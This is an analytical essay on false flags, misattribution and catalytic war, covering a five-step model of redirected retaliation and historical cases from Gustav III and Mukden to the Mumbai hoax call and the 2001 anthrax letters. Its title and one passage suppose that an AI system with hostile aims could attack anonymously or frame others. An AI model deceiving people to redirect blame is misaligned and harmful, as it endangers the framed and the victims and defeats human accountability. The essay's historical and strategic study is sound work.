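# False flags and misattribution: could an attacker, including an AI, make others take the retaliation?

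## What does it mean to redirect retaliation?

Redirected retaliation is retaliation that hits someone other than the attacker. For example, a country that has been bombed might wrongly blame a rival and strike it. This can happen through an honest mistake or because the attacker intended it. An attacker who brought it about deliberately would escape punishment and leave two of its possible enemies fighting each other.

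*Attribution* means deciding who carried out an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. The definition includes confidence because proof is rare. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) point out in *Can you have it both ways?* that without conclusive evidence or a credible confession, someone has to judge what each piece of evidence is worth and how much is enough. *Misattribution* is attribution to the wrong party, whether by honest error, deception or political choice.

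A *false flag* is an act designed to look like the work of a particular other party. It involves a *true attacker*, a *victim* and a *framed party*, whom the false evidence implicates. The phrase probably comes from naval combat, where ships flew an innocuous flag before they engaged, according to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014).

*Opportunistic blame* means accusing a party because doing so is convenient, with little regard for what investigators know, and it needs no false evidence. Pischedda and colleagues suspect something like this happened after the unclaimed attack on the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine, because the only countries to blame Kyiv were Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia. Several of Ukraine's backers accused Moscow, but the four that gave the most aid did not, which suggests that countries' interests do not explain every statement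 about guilt.

*Backlash* is the retaliation, repression and loss of support that an attack brings on whoever people hold responsible, even if they blame the wrong party.

### Silence, denial, framing and luck

An attacker can avoid punishment in several ways, and only one of them is a false flag.

An attacker's simplest option is to say nothing. In 2000 a boat full of explosives rammed the American destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, and nobody claimed the attack. The US government suspected al-Qaida. According to Pischedda and colleagues, Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided against retaliation because they lacked conclusive evidence of who was responsible. Silence kept the case against al-Qaida below the standard of proof both presidents wanted before they would act, though it did not prevent suspicion.

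Denial follows an accusation. Estonia blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and Moscow denied involvement. Estonia did not believe the denial, but officials from other NATO members avoided naming a culprit. A denial can therefore help the accused even if the victim does not believe it, because it gives third parties a reason to stay out of the dispute.

Framing someone else gives the victim a different target for retaliation, which silence and denial do not. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) includes it among four lies that militant groups tell: claiming an attack they did not commit, carrying out an attack and blaming a rival for it (a "false flag"), blaming a rival for somebody else's attack (the "hot potato"), and carrying out an attack and saying nothing. Their false flag is a little looser than the definition above, because it requires only a spoken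 accusation. The hot potato is opportunistic blame by militants. Redirected retaliation draws on all three motives that Jenkins lists for this kind of deception in *False Flags*: deniability, disgracing an opponent by pinning a repugnant act on it, and setting off a general crisis from which the deceiver hopes to benefit.

An attacker can also escape blame by luck. It does nothing to point elsewhere, but the victim suspects somebody else anyway, because of old enmity or a misread clue. From outside, this looks just like a successful false flag, so counting every case of wrong blame as a successful deception would overstate how well false flags work.

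People also often call an attack a false flag when it wasn't one. The phrase is common in conspiracy theories. ISD's *The rise of false flag conspiracy theories in moments of crises* reproduces a video captioned "false flag" that was posted after a shooting in Washington, DC, and drew 3.6 million views. Such an allegation is easy to make and is weak evidence that a false flag took place.

### Why backlash matters

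Attackers would have less reason to hide if attacks on civilians usually achieved their aims. The best-known argument that they do not is *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, by the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006). He compiled 42 policy objectives from the stated aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and graded each outcome as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success. Three objectives, or 7 percent, were total or partial successes, which he counted as wins. Including limited successes raises the figure to 17 percent. For comparison, he cites a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which few people think work well.

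Hezbollah won two of the three successes, against peacekeepers and then against Israel in Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won the third in Sri Lanka. Both organisations mostly attacked military targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved even partial success.

Abrahms explains the pattern with correspondent inference theory, from social psychology, which holds that observers infer a person's purpose from the effects of their actions. A public that sees its civilians dead and its cities in panic concludes that the attacker wants to destroy it, whatever the attacker demands, and so refuses to make concessions. His example is Russia, where about 70 percent of people opposed the first Chechen war in the mid-1990s and most accepted that the Chechens wanted independence. In September 1999 three bombings killed 229 civilians, and the Kremlin quickly blamed Chechens. Six months later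 73 percent of Russians favoured the advance of federal forces into Chechnya, and 19 percent wanted negotiations.

Abrahms adds in a footnote that nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs. This made no difference to his argument, because the public believed that Chechens had done it. But it matters to an attacker who hopes to redirect retaliation, because victims direct both their anger and their inferences about motive at whoever they think is guilty.

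The main criticism of the study is that Abrahms scores groups only on concessions by the target government. He leaves out what he calls intermediate objectives, such as attention and support, though he concedes that terrorism often achieves these. Three months after Palestinian militants hijacked an American airliner in 1969, the UN General Assembly recognised the "inalienable rights" of the Palestinian people. *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, goes further and treats recruits and mobilisation as the real aim of the violence, so a lack of concessions would not mean that the violence had failed.

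A second objection is that every group in the sample was still active in 2001, so the sample could not include movements that had already won and disbanded. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, whose article from the same year opens by claiming that terrorism often works, name three such movements: Greeks in Cyprus, Jews in Palestine and Arabs in Aden. All three persuaded Britain that staying was not worth it. Kydd and Walter also cite Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms replies that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted minor withdrawals as victories. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Kydd and Walter list the withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia, two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, among terrorism's results.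 Abrahms grades it a limited success, since roughly 150,000 more American troops had meanwhile arrived in the region.

Scholarly opinion on this has swung back and forth, as Abrahms (2012) recounts. A later article he wrote with Justin Conrad concludes that the weight of the evidence on attacks against civilians supports his view, though it notes that several studies disagree. Abrahms has a stake in that judgement, but the narrow claim that killing civilians is a poor way to win policy concessions from a government looks sound.

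Abrahms's 7 percent figure measures how often demands were met, though it is often taken for a measure of backlash. He did not count a ruinous response against the groups whose attacks provoked it. An attacker that makes no demands cannot fail by his measure, but its attack will still harden the victim, and somebody will have to suffer for that.

### Provocation, where the attacker wants the blow

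Some groups want the backlash. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) treats terrorist violence as costly signalling, meaning action that demands more sacrifice than a bluffer would accept. Terrorists are too weak to impose their will by force, so they try to change the beliefs of both the enemy government and the population they claim to represent. The article sets out five strategies. Attrition wears the enemy down, intimidation frightens a population into obedience, spoiling wrecks a peace deal, outbidding shows more resolve than rival groups, and provocation seeks a backlash.

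A group goads the government into a response that harms civilians in the group's home territory. Moderates there see what the government is willing to do and move towards the radicals. Kydd and Walter give the example of the Basque group ETA, whose attacks drew years of repression from Madrid, which mobilised many Basques who did not condone the attacks.

The strategy works only against a government capable of what they call middling brutality. A government ready for genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to win over, and one unwilling to punish indiscriminately will not give the group the reaction it wants. They argue that democracies may be easier to provoke because voters want visible action and cannot see more precise measures, such as infiltration and shared intelligence.

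Redirected retaliation borrows the engine of this strategy, the victim's own strength and its hurry to use it. The difference lies in who suffers. The provoker's own constituency takes the blows, and the provoker collects the resentment afterwards, for which people have to know that it exists and what it stands for. In a redirected attack the framed party takes the blows, and the true attacker needs nobody's sympathy. (Writers also use *provocation* for deception or impersonation itself, as Jenkins notes, a usage that goes back to police agents; here it has only Kydd and Walter's sense.)

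The remedy also differs. Kydd and Walter advise a government to strike the terrorists and their immediate backers while sparing the population around them. This is good advice when the government knows who attacked it, but even a careful strike on a framed party achieves what the true attacker wanted.

Spoiling comes closer to redirection than provocation does, because it makes moderates look untrustworthy for violence they did not commit. In 1979, Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the US national security adviser. The culprits were known, and Kydd and Walter interpret the hostage-taking as an attempt to prevent a reconciliation between the two governments.

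### Why terrorists usually need a name

An attacker that wants to coerce its victim has to let the victim know who attacked. Pischedda and colleagues point out that a government hit by an unclaimed attack would infer one set of demands if it suspected Russia and another if it suspected Iran, and could infer none if it had no suspect. Recruits also need a cause they can find and join. Groups that compete for the same limited support have a further reason to claim their attacks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The pattern is clearest in suicide attacks, which groups use mainly to coerce a power they regard as an occupier. Groups claimed almost all the suicide attacks in Pape's data, according to The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks*.

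Most attacks nevertheless go unclaimed. American University reports that 61 percent of attacks were claimed in the 1970s and 12.4 percent from 1998 to 2011, and Small Wars Journal reports that by 2019 more than 90 percent of attacks worldwide went unclaimed. Even when an attack is claimed, the claim is weak evidence of who was responsible. Wright, citing a 2008 count by LaFree and Dugan, notes that only half of the claims from around the turn of the century could be considered valid.

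*The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) offers the most convincing explanation. Leaders claim an attack when they expect it to help them politically and keep quiet when they expect it to hurt them. Foot soldiers often choose softer targets than their leaders would like. Attacks on civilians have the drawbacks already described, and they also provoke counterterrorism efforts that fall mainly on the leadership. The article finds that in worldwide data from 1970 to 2011, leaders were significantly less likely to claim attacks on civilians, while attacks on military targets were more likely to draw competing claims from several groups.

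A terrorist organisation needs a public identity across its campaign but can disown particular attacks within it. Who carried out a disowned attack seldom remains a mystery. Pischedda and colleagues argue that usually only a few parties have both motive and means, and that a victim can often guess correctly without being able to prove it. A group with a manifesto, a territory and a history of similar bombings is unlikely to hide its role for long.

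None of this applies to an attacker that only wants to weaken its victims. A saboteur succeeds when the pipeline stops or the army loses its fuel, and benefits more if nobody learns who did it. The same would be true of any attacker with no demands to make and no followers to win, whether a state's covert service or, hypothetically, an AI system with hostile aims of its own.

### The five steps

For retaliation to land where the true attacker wants it, five things have to happen.

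1. **The true attacker stays hidden.** Its concealment has to survive the investigation as well as the attack.
2. **The evidence points to a chosen party.** Missing evidence produces an unsolved case, which protects the attacker and starts no fight.
3. **The victim believes it.** The framed party therefore has to be one that the victim already thinks capable of the attack and willing to carry it out.
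4. **The victim strikes that party.** The Cole case shows that a government can suspect someone strongly, and even correctly, and still do nothing.
5. **The truth comes out too late to matter.** If it comes out before the strike, the backlash returns to the true attacker. If it comes out afterwards, the victim and the framed party may already have dead of their own to avenge.

Pischedda and colleagues provide experimental evidence on the third step. Their survey respondents read about an unclaimed terrorist attack that, according to intelligence agencies and the media, a fictional foreign armed group had probably committed. Some read that the attack had hit their own country, and others that it had hit a different one. The first group was substantially more likely to name a culprit with confidence, although both had the same information about who was responsible, and anger accounted for part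 of the difference. An angry public may therefore blame a suspect even when a false trail has gaps. But the researchers gave respondents a plausible suspect, and they did not test planted evidence or the behaviour of officials who can consult an intelligence service.

A plan that depends on five steps is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would work about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is invented, and real steps affect one another. The first and last steps are much easier if the victim strikes within days, because the deception only has to hold until then. Waiting months for proof gives investigators more time to find the true attacker.

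## What have false flags achieved, and have they made other states fight?

Most of the famous false flags came from governments that wanted a war and needed an excuse for it. In 1788 King Gustav III of Sweden wanted a war with Russia, but he lacked the authority to start one unprovoked without the consent of the Estates, the national assembly, which had refused it. The head tailor at the Royal Swedish Opera sewed Russian uniforms, and Swedes wore them to attack Puumala, a Swedish outpost on the Russian border. Gustav then went to war with Russia.

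A government that stages an attack on itself has an easier job than an attacker trying to trick another government. The government staging the attack controls the scene and the first reports and decides on the retaliation, whereas the outside attacker has to persuade people it does not control.

### Excuses for wars already planned

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden. The explosion was so weak that a train passed over the spot shortly afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked the local Chinese garrison within hours. The army went on to seize all of Manchuria and set up a puppet state, Manchukuo.

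The plotters, among them Colonel Seishirō Itagaki, were middle-ranking and junior officers who had not told the government in Tokyo. They needed the Japanese public to believe them, and it largely did. Foreign governments were harder to convince. The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which concluded in 1932 that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though it accepted that officers on the spot might have thought they were defending themselves. Japan left the League the next year and kept Manchuria. Participants confirmed the plot only after Japan lost the Second World War.

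Germany faked a Polish attack on 31 August 1939. Alfred Naujocks, an SS officer under orders from Reinhard Heydrich, led a team that seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border. They broadcast a short message in Polish and left a dead man behind as evidence of a Polish raid. The SS faked several incidents that night, murdering concentration camp prisoners and passing off their bodies as casualties. The next morning, when German troops were already inside Poland, Hitler cited Polish attacks on the border in a speech to the Reichstag.

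The story was mainly for Germans, whose press could print no other version. It did not work abroad, and Britain and France declared war two days after the invasion. Naujocks described the operation in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials, so its exposure, like Mukden's, depended on the attacker losing a war.

On 26 November 1939, shells landed on Mainila, a Soviet village near the border with Finland. The Soviet government said that Finnish guns had killed Soviet soldiers and demanded that Finland pull its troops back. The Finns, who had already moved their artillery out of range, denied it and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union invaded four days after the shelling, and the League of Nations expelled it in December. Soviet governments kept to the story for about half a century, until Russian historians checked the reports of the unit supposedly shelled and found no record of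 the losses.

The usual view is that these incidents supplied a pretext for wars that the attackers had already decided on. Documents prove this for Gleiwitz. Hitler had told his army in April to be ready by 1 September, and on 22 August he told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war and that its plausibility did not matter. The invasion that followed Mainila involved several hundred thousand men and could not have been prepared in the four days after the incident. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also fits this view. In early 2022 American officials warned that Russia was planning a false flag there. Russian state media then showed supposed Ukrainian attacks in videos whose metadata had the wrong dates. Independent researchers publicly debunked the videos, but Russia still invaded on 24 February.

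Mukden fits less well, because the officers had decided to conquer Manchuria but the Japanese cabinet had not. The explosion helped them draw in a government that might have stopped them. Gustav's fake Russians similarly helped him go to war despite a reluctant assembly. A pretext seems to matter most when somebody inside the attacking country could still refuse to go to war.

A false flag can also reduce the damage that aggression does to a state's reputation abroad. Kahn (1962), a nuclear strategist, argues in *Some Problems in the Near Future* that large countries do not want to be known for blatant aggression, so they need an excuse that makes an attack seem defensive or at least very limited. A small country seldom looks dangerous enough to provide one. Kahn expected this to change if small countries acquired nuclear weapons. A large power could then fake a missile launch by a small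 one and disarm it by force, and many onlookers would applaud.

### One ring caught, one plan refused

In the summer of 1954 Israel's military intelligence directorate used a group of Egyptian Jews to plant bombs at American, British and Egyptian civilian sites in Egypt. Britain was preparing to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, and the planners hoped that enough disorder would persuade it to keep them there. They wanted the blame to fall on the Muslim Brotherhood, the communists, "local nationalists" or "unspecified malcontents". The plan only just counts as a false flag, because this list was so vague and making the British think Egypt was unsafe mattered more than whom they suspected.

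The operation ended up harming Israel and the agents it had used. Soon after it began, a bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. Egyptian police broke up the ring, and Egypt hanged two of its members. Britain withdrew from the canal as planned. Israeli officials blamed one another for the operation, which the prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had known nothing about. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, after whom the affair is named, resigned under pressure, although later inquiries found that he had not known about it either.

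Small mistakes can expose a staged operation even when a security service runs it on its own soil. In April 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, released film of its officers arresting Ukrainians who had supposedly planned to murder a Russian television presenter. The film showed weapons, Nazi memorabilia and three expansion packs for the computer game The Sims 3. The investigative journalist Eliot Higgins concluded that someone had misunderstood an instruction to get three SIM cards.

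Operation Northwoods, an American plan to create pretexts for invading Cuba, was never carried out, so it misled no one. Brigadier General Edward Lansdale, who ran the covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government, had asked for the pretexts. In March 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, suggested sinking a boat of Cuban refugees, staging a "Communist Cuban terror campaign" in Miami and Washington, and faking the shooting-down of an American aircraft. An earlier memorandum proposed manufacturing proof of Cuban electronic interference if the astronaut John Glenn's flight failed. Kearns and colleagues would call this a "hot potato", because the United States would have been blaming Cuba for something the United States had not done itself.

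The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, sent the plan to the defence secretary on 13 March. At a meeting three days later, President Kennedy told Lemnitzer bluntly that they were not discussing the use of military force, and added that the United States might need the four divisions in Berlin or elsewhere. Lansdale's note of the meeting records Kennedy's objection to the war but no view on the deception.

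In a 1963 paper, Pentagon planners warned that contrived attacks were "inherently, extremely risky" in a democracy because they would be hard to keep secret afterwards. They advised using only the most trusted covert personnel, which ruled out military units. This was a serious constraint, because staging a convincing battle takes many people, any of whom could talk. The planners also discussed staging a "Cuban" attack on another country in the Americas, which could have drawn a third country into the war as well as justifying an American one. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago were possible targets. Both belonged to the Commonwealth, so an attack on them might have persuaded the British public to support a war against Castro.

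### Catalytic war

A *catalytic war* is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. Cold War strategists worried that a third party could start such a war and stay out of it. There was already a literature on the idea by 1962, including Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), and writers on AI have recently returned to it.

Kahn thought that the spread of nuclear weapons would allow many countries to worsen a crisis or start a war between two others for their own purposes. He imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines like the American Polaris boats. It would presumably have no way to tell which of several countries had fired. He added that the attack might be less dangerous for a third power to carry out if another country was the obvious suspect. The attacker in this example plants no evidence, because it can rely on the victim to suspect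 an old enemy. Kahn thought private groups could do the same with suitcase bombs.

Kahn guessed that the international system might have thirty or forty years before it reached breaking point, but he was assuming that nuclear weapons would spread widely. Only nine countries have them, so it is less reassuring than it sounds that more than sixty years have passed without a nuclear war of this kind.

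Other writers used the term for situations without deception. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the 1960s, describes a catalytic attack as a nuclear strike by a small power that wants to force a bigger one to come to its defence. The French had used this possibility to justify having their own bomb. Everyone would know who had fired, and the bigger power's commitments would oblige it to join the war. Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, recalls a Cold War fear that wars among the superpowers' allies would escalate until they drew in the superpowers. Such a war might be unplanned. The plot of *Commander-1*, a novel that Time summarises, is closer to the version that depends on misattribution. China smuggles bombs into New York, Moscow and other places and sets them off by radio, and the two superpowers destroy each other because each assumes that the other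 did it.

The best argument for doubting this predates Kahn's warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that novelists were more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. In his summary of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, American and British threats against Cairo lead to the bombing of Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia because someone has to decide within minutes. Schelling thought the story got to war too easily. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A third party's mischief is dangerous only if it leads a government to decide to attack.

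He thought a government would decide so fast if it believed that whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage. If both superpowers believe this, and each knows that the other does, an unexplained explosion frightens both of them. Each has to consider that the other may attack out of fear of being attacked, and waiting an hour for better evidence could mean losing the forces it would need to retaliate.

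Mischief by a third party is much less likely to start a war when neither side has an advantage in striking first. A country whose missiles are on submarines or in hardened silos can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it has time to check where an explosion came from. Its enemy knows this and has less reason to panic. Schelling therefore preferred forces that could survive an attack to forces that depended on early warning. A government that relies on warning has only a few minutes to choose between launching on what may be a false alarm and risking the loss of its weapons. He also thought that after possible mischief by a third party, the two superpowers could reassure each other by verifying that neither was treating it as the start of a war.

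Schelling's argument is persuasive about haste but helps less with anonymity, which was Kahn's problem. The government that has lost two cities to an unknown submarine could wait a month and still not know whom to punish. If a false trail were good enough to survive a month's investigation, Schelling's remedy would not expose it either. His argument also assumes two powers that can destroy each other. A strong country that suspects a weak one has no need to hurry, but it also has little to fear from punishing the wrong country.

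### The shooting of Ambassador Argov

On 3 June 1982 a gunman shot Shlomo Argov, Israel's ambassador to Britain, in the head outside the Dorchester Hotel in London. Argov was severely injured but lived until 2003. British police soon caught all three attackers, whom The Jerusalem Post names as Hussein Ghassan Said, Marwan al-Banna and Nawaf al-Rosan. They belonged to Abu Nidal's organisation. Abu Nidal, a Palestinian, had broken with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1974, and his men had since murdered several of its envoys. The PLO, led by Yasser Arafat, had its headquarters in Beirut and fighters in southern Lebanon.

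The Israeli cabinet met the next day. According to the Begin Center's *Peace for Galilee Operation*, Prime Minister Menachem Begin told the air force to attack targets in southern Lebanon, Palestinian forces responded with a heavy barrage of Katyusha rockets on northern Israel, and the cabinet met again and decided to invade to protect the people living there. The Begin Center dates that decision to 6 June, while JTA's *In 1982, the shooting of an Israeli diplomat led to war* (2025) says the cabinet ordered the invasion on the evening of 5 June. The Israeli army reached Beirut, and in August Arafat and his fighters had to leave the city.

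The ministers very probably knew that the PLO had not shot Argov. In an account on Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, intelligence officials told Begin that the attack was the work of Abu Nidal, who opposed Arafat and the PLO. Israeli journalists later published a fuller version of the meeting, in which Begin cut the explanation short by replying that they were all PLO, and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, dismissed the distinction with "Abu Nidal, Abu Shmidal". These accounts rest on memory and reporting, so the exact words are uncertain. But Abu Nidal's war with the PLO was no secret, and Israeli intelligence is very unlikely to have left it out.

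Israel had been preparing the invasion for months. MERIP (1982), a journal on the Middle East, reported that September that the decision came well before the shooting, and quoted the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, saying that Israel had been preparing the assault since he took office in August 1981. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had told Sharon in May that an attack would need an internationally recognised provocation, and Sharon did not have one. The border had been quiet. According to the Web of Stories account, not a bullet had come from Lebanon for nine or eleven months, and even after the Israeli bombing the PLO's reply was faint. The Begin Center calls the same reply heavy. Both accounts put the bombing before the rockets, so the rocket fire that officially justified the invasion was itself a response to Israel's retaliation for the shooting.

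Argov's attackers do not seem to have planted anything that pointed to the PLO, so this was not a false flag in the strict sense. Israel, the victim, blamed the PLO opportunistically. The result was still close to what a false-flag attacker would want, because Israel retaliated against the PLO, the gunmen's enemy, even though police had identified the gunmen almost at once.

No one has proved that Abu Nidal planned it this way, but his history gave him every reason to welcome an Israeli attack on Arafat, and he could read in the newspapers that Sharon wanted one. The Jerusalem Post also raises the possibility that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was responsible. If Iraq ordered the shooting to provoke an invasion, this would be a catalytic war started by a state, but the case for that intention rests mostly on who stood to gain. The shooting almost certainly affected when the war began, but the war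 happened mainly because Israeli ministers had wanted to attack the PLO for months. Other shootings of Israeli diplomats have led to nothing comparable. JTA notes that after a gunman killed two members of the embassy staff in Washington in May 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu condemned the murders but did not cite them as a reason to intensify the war in Gaza.

### The hoax call after the Mumbai attacks

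On 26 November 2008 gunmen began a series of attacks in Mumbai that killed 171 people, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). An unknown group calling itself the Deccan Mujahideen claimed responsibility in an email. The Deccan is a region of India, so the name suggested that the attackers were Indian. Police captured one gunman alive on the first night, and he turned out to be Pakistani, which discredited that suggestion. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan.

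A second deception, aimed at Pakistan, followed on 28 November. A man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned President Asif Ali Zardari and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the people behind the attacks. The caller ignored Zardari's attempts to be conciliatory, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on its highest alert, and Pakistani diplomats began asking Western governments to restrain India.

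The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. He told her that he hadn't. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American diplomatic cables, shows that this check nearly failed. On 1 December an official at the Indian foreign ministry told the American embassy that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. For part of that day, until India's national security adviser corrected her, the Americans had an Indian official's word that a threat of war between two nuclear powers was genuine. The official withdrew her statement on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points which Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang, and had assumed that the conversation took place.

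Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *India dismisses hoax call claim*, 2008). Mukherjee replied that he had first heard of the call from third countries, and he accused Pakistan of leaking the story.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited unnamed Pakistani investigators who said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, the militant held for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a smuggled mobile phone in Hyderabad jail. He first rang Mukherjee's office, pretending to be Zardari. The Indian operator promised that the minister would ring back, and Indian officials began to verify the call. Sheikh then rang Zardari, pretending to be Mukherjee. On this account, the Indian ministry also made a real call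 to check on Sheikh's first one, which would explain the verified number.

The story is coherent, but it comes from anonymous officials, and the army's spokesman did not believe that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief. According to Dawn, investigators reached their conclusion within hours and agents raided the jail on 29 November, yet Pakistan's information minister was still defending the call as genuine more than a week later. Either nobody had told her or the government did not want to admit that a prisoner had fooled its president.

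No war followed, partly because officials could easily test the lie by telephoning Mukherjee. Ordinary security checks stopped Sheikh from reaching Mukherjee and Rice, so the only leaders he could have deceived were in Pakistan, where a false Indian threat led to a defensive alert. For that alert to become a war, Pakistan would have had to strike first, or India would have had to mistake the alert for preparations to attack. This is Schelling's problem of two frightened powers, but India gave Pakistan little reason for fear. Its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, told the American ambassador on 29 November that "no one is mobilising". Rice still thought the danger serious enough to cut short a visit to Europe and fly to the region.

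The hoax explains only why India and Pakistan nearly went to war by mistake. India had a real grievance and a well-founded suspicion about the attackers, and it could have struck Pakistan without Sheikh's hoax. Menon, who had at first favoured a visible military response, wrote years later that the government had concluded it would gain more by not attacking. Israel's cabinet went to war in 1982 with weaker grounds for blaming the PLO than India had for blaming Lashkar-e-Taiba.

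A misleading message did help start a war in 1870. On 13 July, Otto von Bismarck released an account of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador, which he had edited to make it seem that the king had snubbed the ambassador. France declared war six days later. Bismarck had two advantages that Sheikh lacked. The conversation had really taken place, and the French government was already angry enough to fight over it.

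### What the cases share, and which ones are missing

In each of these cases that ended in war, the people who could order it were already willing to fight and already regarded whoever was blamed as an enemy. The quality of the deception made little difference. War still followed when the Mukden explosion failed to stop a train and when the police learned who Argov's attackers were. The Lavon ring and the Mumbai caller failed to change the minds of governments that had good reasons not to fight. None of the cases is a clear example of a third party using planted evidence to push two reluctant states into war.

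It may still have happened, because a false flag that worked perfectly would appear in the history books as an attack by the framed party. Outsiders learned the details of Gleiwitz because Germany lost the war and its officers had to testify. Northwoods became public in 1997 only because a board set up to release records on Kennedy's assassination found the documents. States that win their wars and keep their archives closed avoid this kind of exposure.

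The Anglo-American coup in Iran in 1953 gives some idea of what may be missing from the record. CIA agents posing as communists bombed the house of at least one well-known Muslim to turn religious Iranians against the communists and the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The agency judged that its false flags had added to the "positive outcome". It later burned nearly all its files on the coup, and historians cannot say how much the tactic contributed to Mosaddegh's fall.

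Failures also go missing from the record, because historians have little reason to investigate a false flag that convinced nobody and started nothing, while people study how every major war began. The known cases therefore cannot give a success rate, and it isn't clear whether they make false flags look more or less successful than they are. They are better evidence of the conditions under which the tactic has worked, the most common of which is a willing victim.

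## Who gets blamed in the first days after an attack?

A victim can blame the wrong party even if no one deceived it. After a large attack, officials and reporters start naming suspects within hours, before investigators have examined much evidence, and they tend to name people they already feared. How much this helps the true attacker depends on how long the mistake lasts.

### The anthrax letters

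Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Inhaling spores of *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, is often fatal. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The recovered letters were dated September 11 and included the words "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great".

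Those words made Islamist terrorists look responsible. Suspicion of Iraq had other origins. Iraq had admitted in 1995 that it had made anthrax weapons, and UN inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. On 18 October Senator John McCain said on a late-night talk show that some of the anthrax might have come from Iraq. Eight days later ABC News, citing anonymous sources, reported that tests had found bentonite in the spores sent to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader. Bentonite is a clay that can keep a powder from clumping, and ABC presented it as a trademark of Saddam Hussein's weapons programme.

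The spores contained no bentonite. That clay contains aluminium, and the Army's scientists had found silicon in the spores but no aluminium. The White House denied ABC's story, but the network repeated it over the following days. The silicon still looked suspicious, because weapons-makers can add silica to help a powder float. A National Research Council committee later agreed with the FBI that there was no evidence anyone had done this, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011).

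The strain of the bacterium was a much better clue. In October the geneticist Paul Keim identified it as Ames, which came from a cow that had died in Texas in 1981. Only a few laboratories had it, most of them American, and UN inspectors had linked Iraq's weapons to a different strain, Vollum. Someone could have stolen or sold a sample of Ames, so this did not rule Iraq out. But by 9 November, five weeks after doctors confirmed the first case, the FBI was publicly looking for a lone man with scientific training who knew the area around Trenton, New Jersey, where he had posted the letters.

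A retired FBI official told the New York *Daily News* in 2008 that the White House had pressed the bureau's director, Robert Mueller, to prove that al-Qaida was responsible for the anthrax letters. The letters remained politically useful after investigators had stopped suspecting Iraq. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council, recalled how little anthrax had shut down the US Senate, and then described how much Iraq might have. He did not accuse Iraq of sending the letters. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed to the invasion that began the next month, because it had other stated grounds and many Americans also believed that Iraq had a role in the September 11 attacks.

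Once the FBI was looking for an American scientist, it spent years investigating the wrong one, Steven Hatfill. He was a doctor who had worked until 1999 at the Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, called him a "person of interest". No evidence linked him to the attacks, according to Truthout's *DOJ FBI Close Investigation Into 2001 Anthrax Attacks*. Agents watched him round the clock, and Louisiana State University fired him after hearing from the Justice Department. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million and formally cleared him.

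Genetic evidence cleared Hatfill and implicated one of his former colleagues. When scientists grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual because they carried mutations. The FBI's scientists developed tests for four of these mutations and used them on more than a thousand samples of Ames from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029. Hatfill could obtain Ames when he was at the institute, but he never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept.

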